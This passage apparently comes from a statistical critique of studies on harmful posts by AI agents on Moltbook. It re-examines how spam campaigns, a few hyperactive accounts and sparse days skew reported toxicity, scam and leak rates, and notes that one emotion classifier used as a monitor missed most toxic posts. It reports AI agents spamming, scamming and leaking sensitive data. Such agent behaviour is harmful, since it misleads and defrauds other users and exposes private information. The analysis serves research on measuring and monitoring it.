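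The campaigns had a much larger effect on Jiang and colleagues' five-day rate. Their data contain 8,244 harmful posts, 61% of them from that hour. Leaving out the hour lowers the rate from 18.6% to 8.8%. The share of toxic posts falls from 10.4% to 1.8%, while the share of malicious posts rises from 1.4% to 1.6% because the spam contained few scams.

Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the number of posts in an hour and the share that were harmful. They suggest that agents in a busy crowd enter a kind of frenzy and follow the mood of the group over their own judgment. A simpler explanation for the busiest hour is that two accounts wrote about 80% of the posts.

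One extreme hour can't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation is also 0.77 when computed from the hours' ranks, which limits the influence of any single hour. But activity grew rapidly over the five days, so the busy hours were also the later ones, and spammers and scammers may have arrived along with everyone else.

The spam also weakens the check on GPT-5.2's accuracy. A random sample of 381 posts from these data would include about 62 from the two campaigns, so about a sixth of the test would measure only how well the model handles two repeated messages.

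Other models may classify the slogan differently. Brach and colleagues used a classifier that labels the main emotion in each post, and it labeled only 63 posts over 12 days as angry. Their data probably include the slogan campaign, because their busiest author wrote about 5,000 posts. A monitor using that classifier would have missed nearly all the posts that GPT-5.2 labeled toxic.

### The ten most harmful authors

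Zerhoudi and colleagues list the ten authors, out of 30,528, with the most unsafe posts and comments. These ten produced 141,258 unsafe items, or 20.5% of the total. The paper gives each author's number of unsafe items and the share of the author's items that were unsafe. Dividing the number by the share gives roughly how many items each author wrote.

| Authors, by rank | Unsafe items | Share unsafe | Estimated total items |
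|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,447 | 35.0% | 64,100 |
| 2 to 7 | 91,541 | 63.5% to 65.4% | 141,400 |
| 8 | 13,285 | 23.6% | 56,300 |
| 9 and 10 | 13,985 | 99.1% and 93.9% | 14,500 |
| All ten | 141,258 | 51% | 276,300 |
| Everyone else | 547,160 | 24.7% | 2,218,500 |

The ten authors wrote about 11% of the filtered data. Without them, the unsafe share falls only from 27.6% to about 24.7%.

Ranking authors by their number of unsafe items can pick out those who simply write a lot. The eighth author's items were unsafe less often than average, so removing this author alone would slightly raise the overall unsafe rate. The ninth and tenth authors wrote far less, but almost everything they wrote was unsafe.

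Authors 2 to 7 are so alike that one operator may have run several of them. Their unsafe shares are within two percentage points of each other, and their comments are off-topic about equally often. Similar instructions or a shared model could also explain the resemblance. If one operator ran all six, that operator produced 13% of all unsafe items.

The first author's comments are nearly all alike, with an average similarity of 0.93 (1 means identical in meaning). Yet 35% of this author's items are labeled unsafe, 42.5% "edgy" (mildly provocative but harmless) and the rest safe. The labeling method may therefore be giving different labels to texts that hardly differ.

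### Rates per item and per author

The average author's unsafe share is 28.7%, close to the 27.6% for all items, but the match is partly a coincidence and doesn't show that busy and quiet authors are equally harmful. Without the ten authors, the average over authors stays at 28.7% while the rate per item drops to 24.7%, so among the remaining authors, busier ones tend to be less harmful. Including the ten raises the rate per item to 27.6%, which closes most of the gap.

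Another average in the same table, 78.65 unsafe items per author, can't be right. With 30,528 authors, it would mean 2.4 million unsafe items, but the paper's total is 688,418, or 22.6 per author. The average number of items of any kind is 81.7 per author, so the researchers may have averaged the wrong column. The recomputed rates don't use this average, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

The filter probably hides some of the concentration. The three busiest accounts in the full collection made 2.19 million contributions. If the filter had kept them all, these accounts and the ten most harmful authors would have left fewer than 30,000 items for more than 30,000 other authors, or less than one each. The filter must therefore have removed at least some of the three accounts' contributions, and probably most of them. The harm rate for the full collection would depend more on how harmful the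 removed contributions were than on anything the ten authors did.

### When a few accounts matter most

In these data, a few accounts distorted counts, short windows and narrow categories far more than they distorted the overall rates for longer periods. Suppose a group produces a share s of all items, a share g of the group's items is harmful, and the overall rate is p. Removing the group lowers the overall rate by

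s(g − p) / (1 − s)

The change is small if the group produces few of the items or is only slightly more harmful than average.

| What is removed | Share of items | Harmful share within it | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten authors in Zerhoudi and colleagues | 11.1% | 51% | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Two accounts in *When Agents Talk* | 3.1% | 100% (assumed) | 18.3% | 15.6% |
| Busiest hour in Jiang and colleagues | 16.9% | 66.7% | 18.6% | 8.8% |
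| Two harmful hyperactive agents in the example population | 10% | 30% | 3.45% | 0.5% |

Removing the ten authors and removing the two invented agents both lower the rate by about 2.9 points, but that is only a tenth of the original rate in the first case and six-sevenths in the second. An author's harmful share cannot exceed 100%, so it can be at most 3.6 times the average when 27.6% of all items are harmful, but up to 100 times the average when only 1% are. A broad definition of harm therefore makes a rate less sensitive to a few extreme accounts, although it also groups insults with password theft.

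*When Agents Talk* reports 3,378 malicious posts. The largest group of similar posts, a scam involving automated trading signals, made up 6.13% of them (about 207 posts) and came from only two users. Another group, with links to cryptocurrency scams, made up 3.32% (about 112 posts) and came from 112 users.

The trading scam appeared in almost twice as many posts as the cryptocurrency links, but 56 times as many users posted the links. Blocking two accounts would have stopped the trading scam, while stopping the links would have required action against 112. The overall harmful rate doesn't show this difference, because it would still be 18.2% without the two trading scammers.

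One agent had an even larger effect on the leak counts in *Agents in the Wild*, producing 8,118 (32%) of the 25,376 possible leaks of sensitive information that the paper reports. All 8,118 fall into three categories: program settings, internet addresses and internal web links. The agent produced 65% of the possible leaks in those categories.

Daily rates can be unstable even without a hyperactive account, because some days have little activity. The attack rate in *Agents in the Wild* reached 20% on the second day and then settled near 4%. Jiang and colleagues counted only 351 posts that day, so a few dozen posts could have caused much of the spike.

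### What readers can check with public data

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released their labeled posts in *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* but left out who wrote each post to protect privacy. Readers can recompute the overall rate, see how GPT-5.2 labeled repeated texts, and exclude posts containing the slogan. But they can't compute a rate per author or find other accounts that produced a large share of the harmful posts.

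The dataset that Brach and colleagues released has no harm labels, but it includes author names and posting times for all the days in Jiang and colleagues' study. A reader could match posts by their text across the two datasets to link Jiang and colleagues' harm labels to author names. The reader could then average the harm rate over authors and measure how the overall rate changes when any one account is removed. Some matches would be ambiguous because different authors posted identical texts.

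The posts and comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected are public too, so someone with enough computing power could repeat the labeling on all eight million items, including those the filter removed. That would test whether the 27.6% holds for the full collection and whether a few accounts matter more there. People would still need to check a random sample of the labels.

The totals and timeline in *When Agents Talk* are enough to calculate the 15.6%, but not to check whether every campaign post counted as harmful. That would take a table with one row per post, giving its label, its time and a random code used for all of its author's posts, so that readers could group posts by author without seeing names. If the table also included the text of each post, anyone could search Moltbook for the text and find the author. Leaving the text out would protect authors better, and readers could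 still recompute every rate in the paper, with any account included or left out.
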